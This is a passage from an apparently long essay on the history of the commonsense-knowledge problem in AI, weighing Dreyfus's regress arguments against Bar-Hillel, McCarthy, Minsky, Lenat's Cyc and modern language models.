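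Dreyfus called the result an antinomy, a pair of claims that both seem necessary but contradict each other. There must always be a broader context, or there is no way to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. But there must also be a last context that needs no interpretation, or the program can never begin. In 1965 Dreyfus had discussed the infinity of facts, the threat of regress and the circularity of context under separate headings, but in 1972 he combined them in one argument.

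Dreyfus's solution was to deny that facts and situations are separate. He argued that people are already in a situation, which gives them whatever facts they have, so they don't start with neutral facts and work out what situation they are in. On this view, it is a mistake to have a computer start from facts.

This last step conflates the plausible claim that our concerns determine which facts we notice and state with the much less plausible claim that they produce those facts. A toy box is bigger than a fountain pen whatever anyone wants with it. If the first claim is right, a programmer needs to build a machine that notices facts selectively, but the claim doesn't show that this is impossible. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in 1973, complained of a confusion like this throughout. He thought Dreyfus's philosophy strongly tended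 to erase the distinction between a problem and how it seems to the person solving it.

### Whether the regress can stop

Dreyfus noticed that people use the situation to understand words and the words to understand the situation, but he assumed that a computer must do this in separate steps and fix the context first. The regress depends on this order. Papert had already described a program by Adolfo Guzman that did not follow it. The program divided a picture of a scene into separate objects. One of its clues was a place where one edge runs into another to form a T. A T alone does not show which of the three regions that meet there belong to an object and which to the background. The program combined many such clues to interpret the whole scene.

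A program could treat situations similarly. A whisper may come from a spy or from a parent with a sleeping baby, and a dinner jacket may belong to a spy, a waiter or a bridegroom. Neither clue identifies the situation alone, but a spy film explains both more easily than a nursery does. The program would compare whole interpretations and keep the one that fits most of the clues. It would need to detect each feature in the same way every time, but the feature's meaning could vary with the situation. Dreyfus's argument rules out features with a fixed meaning, and he treated this as if it ruled out starting from any fixed features.

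The endless features of a room are also a smaller problem for a translator than for a robot. A story's writer has already chosen what to mention, so a reader of the story about John never learns the air pressure. The reader still has to supply the background knowledge that makes sense of what the writer mentions.

Dreyfus could fairly answer that Guzman had decided in advance that edges matter, and that somebody would likewise have to list the possible situations and the clues for each. In 1972 nobody knew how to do this for ordinary life. But this is the question Bar-Hillel asked McCarthy about choosing premises, applied to contexts, and it raises a hard problem, not an objection in principle.

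Williams had another objection to the regress argument. Dreyfus, like Wittgenstein, held that explanations end in facts about how people live. On this view, we simply catch on to some things and not to others. Williams accepted that there are such facts but could not tell whether they were meant to belong to the whole species or to differ between cultures. Either way, he saw no reason to expect them to be inexplicable. Until someone gave a reason, he thought it would remain unclear why a programmer could not build them, or "some weak but adequate version of them", into a machine.

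Dreyfus had come close to proposing this himself. On page 222 he suggested that people avoid the hierarchy of contexts because each situation continues the last, so what mattered a moment ago guides what they notice now. This only moves the regress into the past, since the series of situations must have begun somewhere. He answered that babies are born ready to respond to some things that matter for survival, such as nipples and smiles. He wrote that programming such reflexes and letting the computer learn "might be a way out".

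Dreyfus had two reservations. The first was that nobody in artificial intelligence was working this way, except for the work in one MIT memo, which had apparently led nowhere. The second was that nobody could explain how a child gets from fixed responses to an adult's flexible grasp of meaning. Dreyfus argued that either the child can override the normal significance of any fact, in which case no fixed features can be the starting point, or fixed features are enough, in which case the adult's flexibility is an illusion.

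A third possibility is that the child starts with fixed responses and learning changes them. A baby may respond to every smile in the same way and later learn that some smiles are insincere. Dreyfus was right that nobody could explain how this happens, but every child who learns to talk shows that it does. Inborn responses therefore do end the regress, because the child can respond to something without first having to recognise a context. This does not settle whether a machine could learn as a child does, a question that Bar-Hillel's 1962 verdict on learning machines had also left open.

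According to Brey, Dreyfus later accepted that the basic assumptions of neural networks, which learn from examples and need no explicit rules, fit his own view of intelligence. He doubted that these networks would generalise as people do. Someone who has only eaten apples indoors knows that they are edible outdoors too, and Dreyfus thought that a network might need a body and a human upbringing to judge such things as well as a person does. This objection concerns how much a machine would have to learn and does not depend on the regress.

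### How much Dreyfus claimed

In a letter printed in The New York Review of Books in June 1974, Dreyfus protested that he had explicitly denied offering a proof of impossibility. He restated the Bond example, with a book in place of the box, and concluded that there seem to be "no neutral facts" from which to analyse a situation. Williams apologised for overlooking the denial but doubted that Dreyfus had kept to it. He pointed to the end of chapter 6, where Dreyfus seems to call one option impossible and say that the only alternative is to understand facts as a product of the situation, a view that Dreyfus took to rule out computer programs. Haugeland, defending Dreyfus in a letter of his own, called the position "negative and conjectural" so far.

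Williams had good reason for his doubt. Dreyfus had criticised Bar-Hillel for moving between "impractical" and "impossible", but he did something similar. He ended the chapter by promising to show later why "the human form of life cannot be programmed", yet a few pages on he wrote that only experiment can determine how far better machines and programs will get. He also restricted his conclusion to the level of information processing, as opposed to the laws of physics, so even if the regress argument were sound, it would not rule out a machine that reproduced the physical working of a brain.

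Dreyfus described this revision in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* (1998). He had taken Bar-Hillel's argument "one step further", from facts to context, but he now thought that even this was "not quite right". He argued that people are always in a context, so the ambiguity of "pen" never arises for them to resolve. As evidence he noted that nobody had noticed how ambiguous language is until attempts at machine translation had wasted much time and money. This is evidence about what people notice, which, as Papert had objected thirty years earlier, reveals little about how their brains work. In the same article Dreyfus wrote that talking to computers in ordinary language was "not in principle impossible", though he doubted that current techniques would ever achieve it. He still held that nobody could even begin to write down the shared human background as a set of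 beliefs, so his claim of impossibility now applied only to machines built that way.

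## The commonsense-knowledge problem and the attempts to solve it

The difficulty that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus had described was known to researchers by the 1980s as the commonsense-knowledge problem. It is the problem of giving a program, in a form it can use, the everyday understanding that people take for granted. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) divided it into three questions: how to organise everyday knowledge so that a program can draw inferences from it, how to represent a skill as a set of facts, and how a program can apply the relevant knowledge in a particular situation. He wrote that none of these questions had a generally accepted answer, though nobody had proved them unanswerable.

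Bar-Hillel raised the question about inference in 1960, when he denied that anyone had a serious plan for making a machine infer what an intelligent person would. He had raised the question about relevance earlier, at Teddington, though Dreyfus seems to have come to it independently. The question about skill is Dreyfus's own. In 1962 Bar-Hillel listed "know-how" among a translator's needs, but he meant intelligence in general. Dreyfus was concerned with practical skill, which he doubted facts could express.

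### The second kite

In 1972 Eugene Charniak, a student of Minsky's at MIT, was working on a program to understand children's stories. In one story, Penny and Janet go shopping for presents on Jack's birthday. Janet chooses a kite, but Penny tells her that Jack has one already and "will make you take it back". Readers know that "it" is the new kite. A program that picks the last kite mentioned will choose Jack's old one, because it can't work out from the grammar that people return new purchases to shops and keep their old things.

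Charniak gave his program stored knowledge about situations such as birthdays. A mention of a birthday activated small routines, called demons, which checked later sentences for likely consequences, such as an unwanted present. Papert and his colleague Goldstein pointed out how much the demons had to add, because the story does not include the facts that the presents are for Jack, that the kite is meant as a present, or that someone who has a thing does not want another.

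In his introduction to the 1979 edition, Dreyfus attacked the last of these additions. He pointed out that people who have a dollar bill, a cookie or a marble are usually glad of another. A programmer could list these exceptions, but they have exceptions of their own. One cookie is plenty if it is three feet wide, unless the person is a cookie monster. Dreyfus concluded that any rule about human behaviour holds only if everything else is equal, and that nobody can spell out what this means without an endless regress of exceptions. In 1972 he had described a regress of contexts.

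Minsky also thought that a child's common sense was harder to program than adult expertise, but for a different reason. His 1982 paper *Why People Think Computers Can't* compared two programs from MIT. James Slagle's program used about a hundred facts to get an A on a college calculus exam. Terry Winograd's program, which moved children's building blocks, needed about a thousand pieces of knowledge, which were of more kinds and interacted in more ways. So Minsky saw common sense as a bigger and messier body of knowledge than calculus, while Dreyfus thought that it was not a body of knowledge at all. The poor results of the story programs fit both views.

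### Rules that allow for exceptions

McCarthy had meanwhile worked out a way to reason with rules that have exceptions. In standard logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Everyday reasoning is different, as McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, illustrated. If you know that he has a car, you may conclude that you can ask him for a lift. You drop the conclusion on hearing that the car is being repaired, and return to it on hearing that it will be ready in half an hour. His method, circumscription, lets a program assume that a property applies to as few things as its stated facts allow. Applied to the kite, the rule might be:

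has(x, y) ∧ ¬exception(x, y) → ¬wants-another(x, y)

In words, if x has a y, and this is not an exceptional case, then x does not want another y. Suppose the program has been told only that cookies and marbles are exceptions. Circumscription lets it assume that there are no others, so it concludes that Jack does not want a second kite. If it is later told that Jack likes to fly two kites at once, it drops the conclusion without changing the rule.

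This answers the regress as Dreyfus stated it, because a program can use a rule without first listing every exception, just as a reader can understand the story without thinking about cookie monsters. But somebody still has to enter the exceptions that matter, and Dreyfus was right that these are not usually stated in a story. McCarthy suggested that speakers follow a convention of mentioning such exceptions. Someone who orders a birdcage need not say that the bird can fly, but must say if it is a penguin and so needs no roof. This convention works only between people who already know what birds are normally like, and a program lacks that knowledge.

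### Common sense as know-how

Dreyfus argued more broadly in 1979 that common sense consists mostly of skills. People learn to swim by practising, without building a description of their muscles, and he thought they learn how to behave among other people in much the same way. A reader can work out how Jack will react by imagining being given a second kite, without needing a rule about presents. In 1992 Dreyfus added an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In some societies, a person who immediately gives back an identical gift insults the giver, so a good return gift must be different and come later. Members of these societies have a feel for the timing that they could not state as a rule.

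People may well learn these things without rules, but it doesn't follow that a program needs the same skills to understand a story about them. A reader who cannot swim can understand a story about a swimmer, and a foreigner who has read Bourdieu can see why the hasty gift gave offence. Dreyfus could reply that such readers draw on other skills and feelings, but he would then need to show that nothing else could take their place.

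McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, answered an article by the two Dreyfus brothers. He accepted their history of the field as roughly correct. He wrote that he had always expected artificial intelligence to be a hard scientific problem, because his own programme had seemed difficult when he proposed it in 1958. The commonsense-knowledge problem was still unsolved, he wrote, but "you need more than that fact to prove it unsolvable". Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s and had begun to formalise reasoning with exceptions only in the late 1970s.

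McCarthy also questioned the brothers' alternative, which was that a child who plays with water and blocks for years may learn a stock of typical cases with no theory behind them. He could not see how a "typical" case differed from the generality that a theory needs, and he noted that they had not described the ability to recognise similar cases. Like Papert, he distrusted introspection, because a recognition that feels immediate may still have many steps. These are good objections to the brothers' account of the mind. His defence of his own programme, that "science takes a long time", is weaker because it could be made for a hopeless programme too.

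### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, thought his predecessors had simply not written down enough. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, offered it as a cure for brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail on problems their builders did not foresee. In 1983 McCarthy had given the example of Mycin, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera, who would probably die long before the treatment ended.

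Cyc is the closest thing to a direct test of the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel dismissed. Lenat mainly wanted to record what encyclopedias leave out because their writers assume every reader knows it, for example that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a century of human labour had produced about a million such statements. He had hoped that a million would be enough for the program to start learning from texts by itself.

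Lenat's staff found many of Cyc's statements by a method that follows naturally from Bar-Hillel's argument. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how they took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", it refers to the barn. The staff then wrote down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and made each statement as general as they could. One rule about the classification of living things saved them from entering about a hundred million separate statements, such as that a moose is not a mouse. Cyc could therefore derive trillions of conclusions from a finite store, as Bar-Hillel had allowed that a machine might.

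Cyc also partly represented circumstances. Lenat's staff assigned each statement to one or more contexts and listed each context's assumptions. For example, the statement that you can see people's noses but not their hearts belongs to a context that assumes enough light and no heart surgery. Contexts let a program reason differently about a spy film and a nursery, but the program must still determine which context applies.

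Dreyfus discussed one of Lenat's examples: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" refers to the dog, but in "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" refers to the window. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining how they would feel in front of the shop and drawing on their experience of getting closer to things behind a barrier. Lenat replied that Cyc needed only descriptions of feelings and movements detailed enough for simple reasoning about people who have them. He seems to be right about these three sentences, since a few facts about pets, glass and noses would be enough. The project was meant to find out whether anyone could supply enough facts for all the other sentences.

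Dreyfus's stronger objection was that the more facts a program has, the longer it takes to find the relevant ones, whereas people who know a subject well find it easier to think of what matters. Lenat admitted that search slows down as knowledge grows, and proposed adding knowledge about knowledge. He would wait until the program could find good answers, but only slowly, then ask what people know that lets them skip most of the search, and add that to the program. Dreyfus answered that such rules would be "just more meaningless facts" and might make the problem worse.

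The later history of Cyc partly supports both Lenat and Dreyfus. Lenat and Marcus report that its general method of proof, which could in principle use any statement, failed to finish in time on more than a million consecutive attempts. The staff turned it off about ten years before that report, and Cyc used more than 1,100 specialised reasoners instead. One stores in advance everything that follows from chains of location, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without working through each step. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often built another reasoner from the answer. Lenat's remedy therefore worked, and Dreyfus was wrong to think that knowledge about search could not help, but people had to keep supplying that knowledge for one kind of problem at a time.

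By 2023 the project had taken four decades and 2,000 person-years and had entered tens of millions of statements. That was more than Minsky had thought a very great intelligence would need, even after the tenfold increase he offered to sceptics, although he was counting slightly different units. Cyc did find some commercial uses. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reports that it flagged a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people who had once sat next to each other knew each other. But Liu, in *Cyc*, put the cost at 200 million dollars, found "no evidence of its general intelligence", and blamed the company's secrecy for making matters worse. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu's verdict that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram was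 kinder in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), calling Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it.

The result is strong evidence for Bar-Hillel's practical claim that nobody could supply a machine with a reader's knowledge by writing it down. It does not prove that the encyclopedia is impossible, since a different design might have done better.

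### Who took the problem from Bar-Hillel

McCarthy, Minsky, Dreyfus and Haugeland all met or discussed Bar-Hillel's argument. It is less clear whether Lenat knew of it. In 1995 he asked how a program could tell which "pen" is meant in "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box", but gave no source for the question. The first sentence is almost word for word Bar-Hillel's, and Masterman had used the second against him. By then people in the field had been repeating the example for 35 years, so Lenat could have picked it up without reading either author. In 2023 he and Marcus used "pen" again, this time to mean a penitentiary.

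The frame problem resembles the question about relevance that Bar-Hillel put to McCarthy in 1958, but it has a separate origin. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, while trying to state the effects of actions in logic. If a man drives to the airport, his car's location changes, but its colour and the position of his desk do not. A program that reasons by strict deduction must be told what stays the same, and a separate statement for everything that each action leaves unchanged would be unmanageable. Philosophers later used the name more broadly, for the problem of knowing what is relevant to anything, which is the kind of question Bar-Hillel had asked.

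*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2015), credits Bar-Hillel with discussing the need for real-world knowledge as early as 1960, then immediately gives an example of Winograd's. A city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. "They" refers to the council in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. Such pairs are now called Winograd schemas, and in 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them as a test of machine understanding. Davis helped to develop the test, so one of its designers knew Bar-Hillel's argument, but the form of the questions came from Winograd.

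### What language models changed

In 2015 Davis and Marcus showed that Google Translate still made the kind of mistake Bar-Hillel had predicted. It correctly used different German verbs for an electrician who is working and a telephone that is working. But when a few more words separated the noun from the verb, as in "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working", it described the electrician as functioning properly. The program relied on which words often occur close together, like Bar-Hillel's imaginary program that linked pens with ink. Lenat had concluded more generally in 1995 that statistics "do not resolve such questions".

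Language models have since proved him wrong. They are neural networks trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and nobody gives them a list of facts about boxes or barns. By 2019 the best models answered about nine in ten of the original Winograd schemas correctly, and current models routinely resolve such sentences, including the one about the box and the pen. The well-known examples are weak evidence by themselves, because the answers may have been in the training text. Ordinary translation is better evidence because it constantly involves new ambiguous sentences.

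Bar-Hillel's claim that "no existing or imaginable program" could find the right meaning of "pen" is therefore false. His claim that a translator needs knowledge of the world may still be true, if training on text gives a model such knowledge or something that serves the same purpose. Language models are also not evidence against what he said about writing the facts down, because their builders did not write them down. In 1951 he said that a machine would need either statistics for a whole language or the ability to learn, and language models have both.

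In 2023, Lenat and Marcus doubted that language models understood much. They reported that ChatGPT had answered that Romeo commits suicide, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They wanted to combine language models with a system like Cyc, which can show each step of its reasoning. Current models answer such simple questions correctly, so the example is now much weaker evidence, but Lenat and Marcus's argument for checkable reasoning does not depend on it.

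### Dreyfus on neural networks

Dreyfus welcomed neural networks in 1992 because they answered a question that had troubled him for years, namely what could produce intelligence if symbols and rules do not. Training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections, so its designer does not need a theory of the subject. He cited NETtalk, which learned to read English text aloud. Researchers who trained it several times from different starting points found that it did not consistently pick out the same features from the text.

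Dreyfus still expected neural networks to generalise badly. He told a story about an army network that seemed to have learned to recognise tanks among trees but had really learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Nobody has traced the story to a documented experiment, though networks do make mistakes of this sort. In his view, if the designer prevents such mistakes by limiting what the network can learn, the intelligence is the designer's, and if a person chooses the training examples, it is partly that person's. He preferred reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, and noted that one such program already played backgammon like a good tournament player. But he argued that people judge by their needs and feelings whether they have acted well, and that a machine without a body or an upbringing would need somebody to write a rule for that. He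 thought substantial progress highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Dreyfus's critique of symbolic AI has held up well. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that time was on his side, and the success of language models has since strengthened his case. These models acquired their grasp of everyday situations from examples, without a theory of common sense, much as he said people do.

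His claims about what a learner must be like have held up less well. He thought that a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, as well as human concerns, to generalise sensibly. Language models have no childhood or human desires, yet they can identify what "it" refers to in the example about wanting a dog in a window. Human preferences do shape them, since people write the text they learn from and rate some of their answers, and Dreyfus could say that their intelligence still comes from people. But he had used that argument to predict that networks would not adapt to new contexts, and language models adapt to a great many.

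Dreyfus had considered a similar case in a television debate, when his opponents cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind all her life and could not read braille, so she had gained her common sense by listening to people read aloud. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved through the world, and that these might be necessary for learning common sense even from books. That reply is reasonable for Madeleine, but it does not apply to a language model, which has only the books. A defender of Dreyfus could say that the books record what people with bodies have felt and done. If so, a machine can get from text much of what Dreyfus thought it could get only from living a human life.
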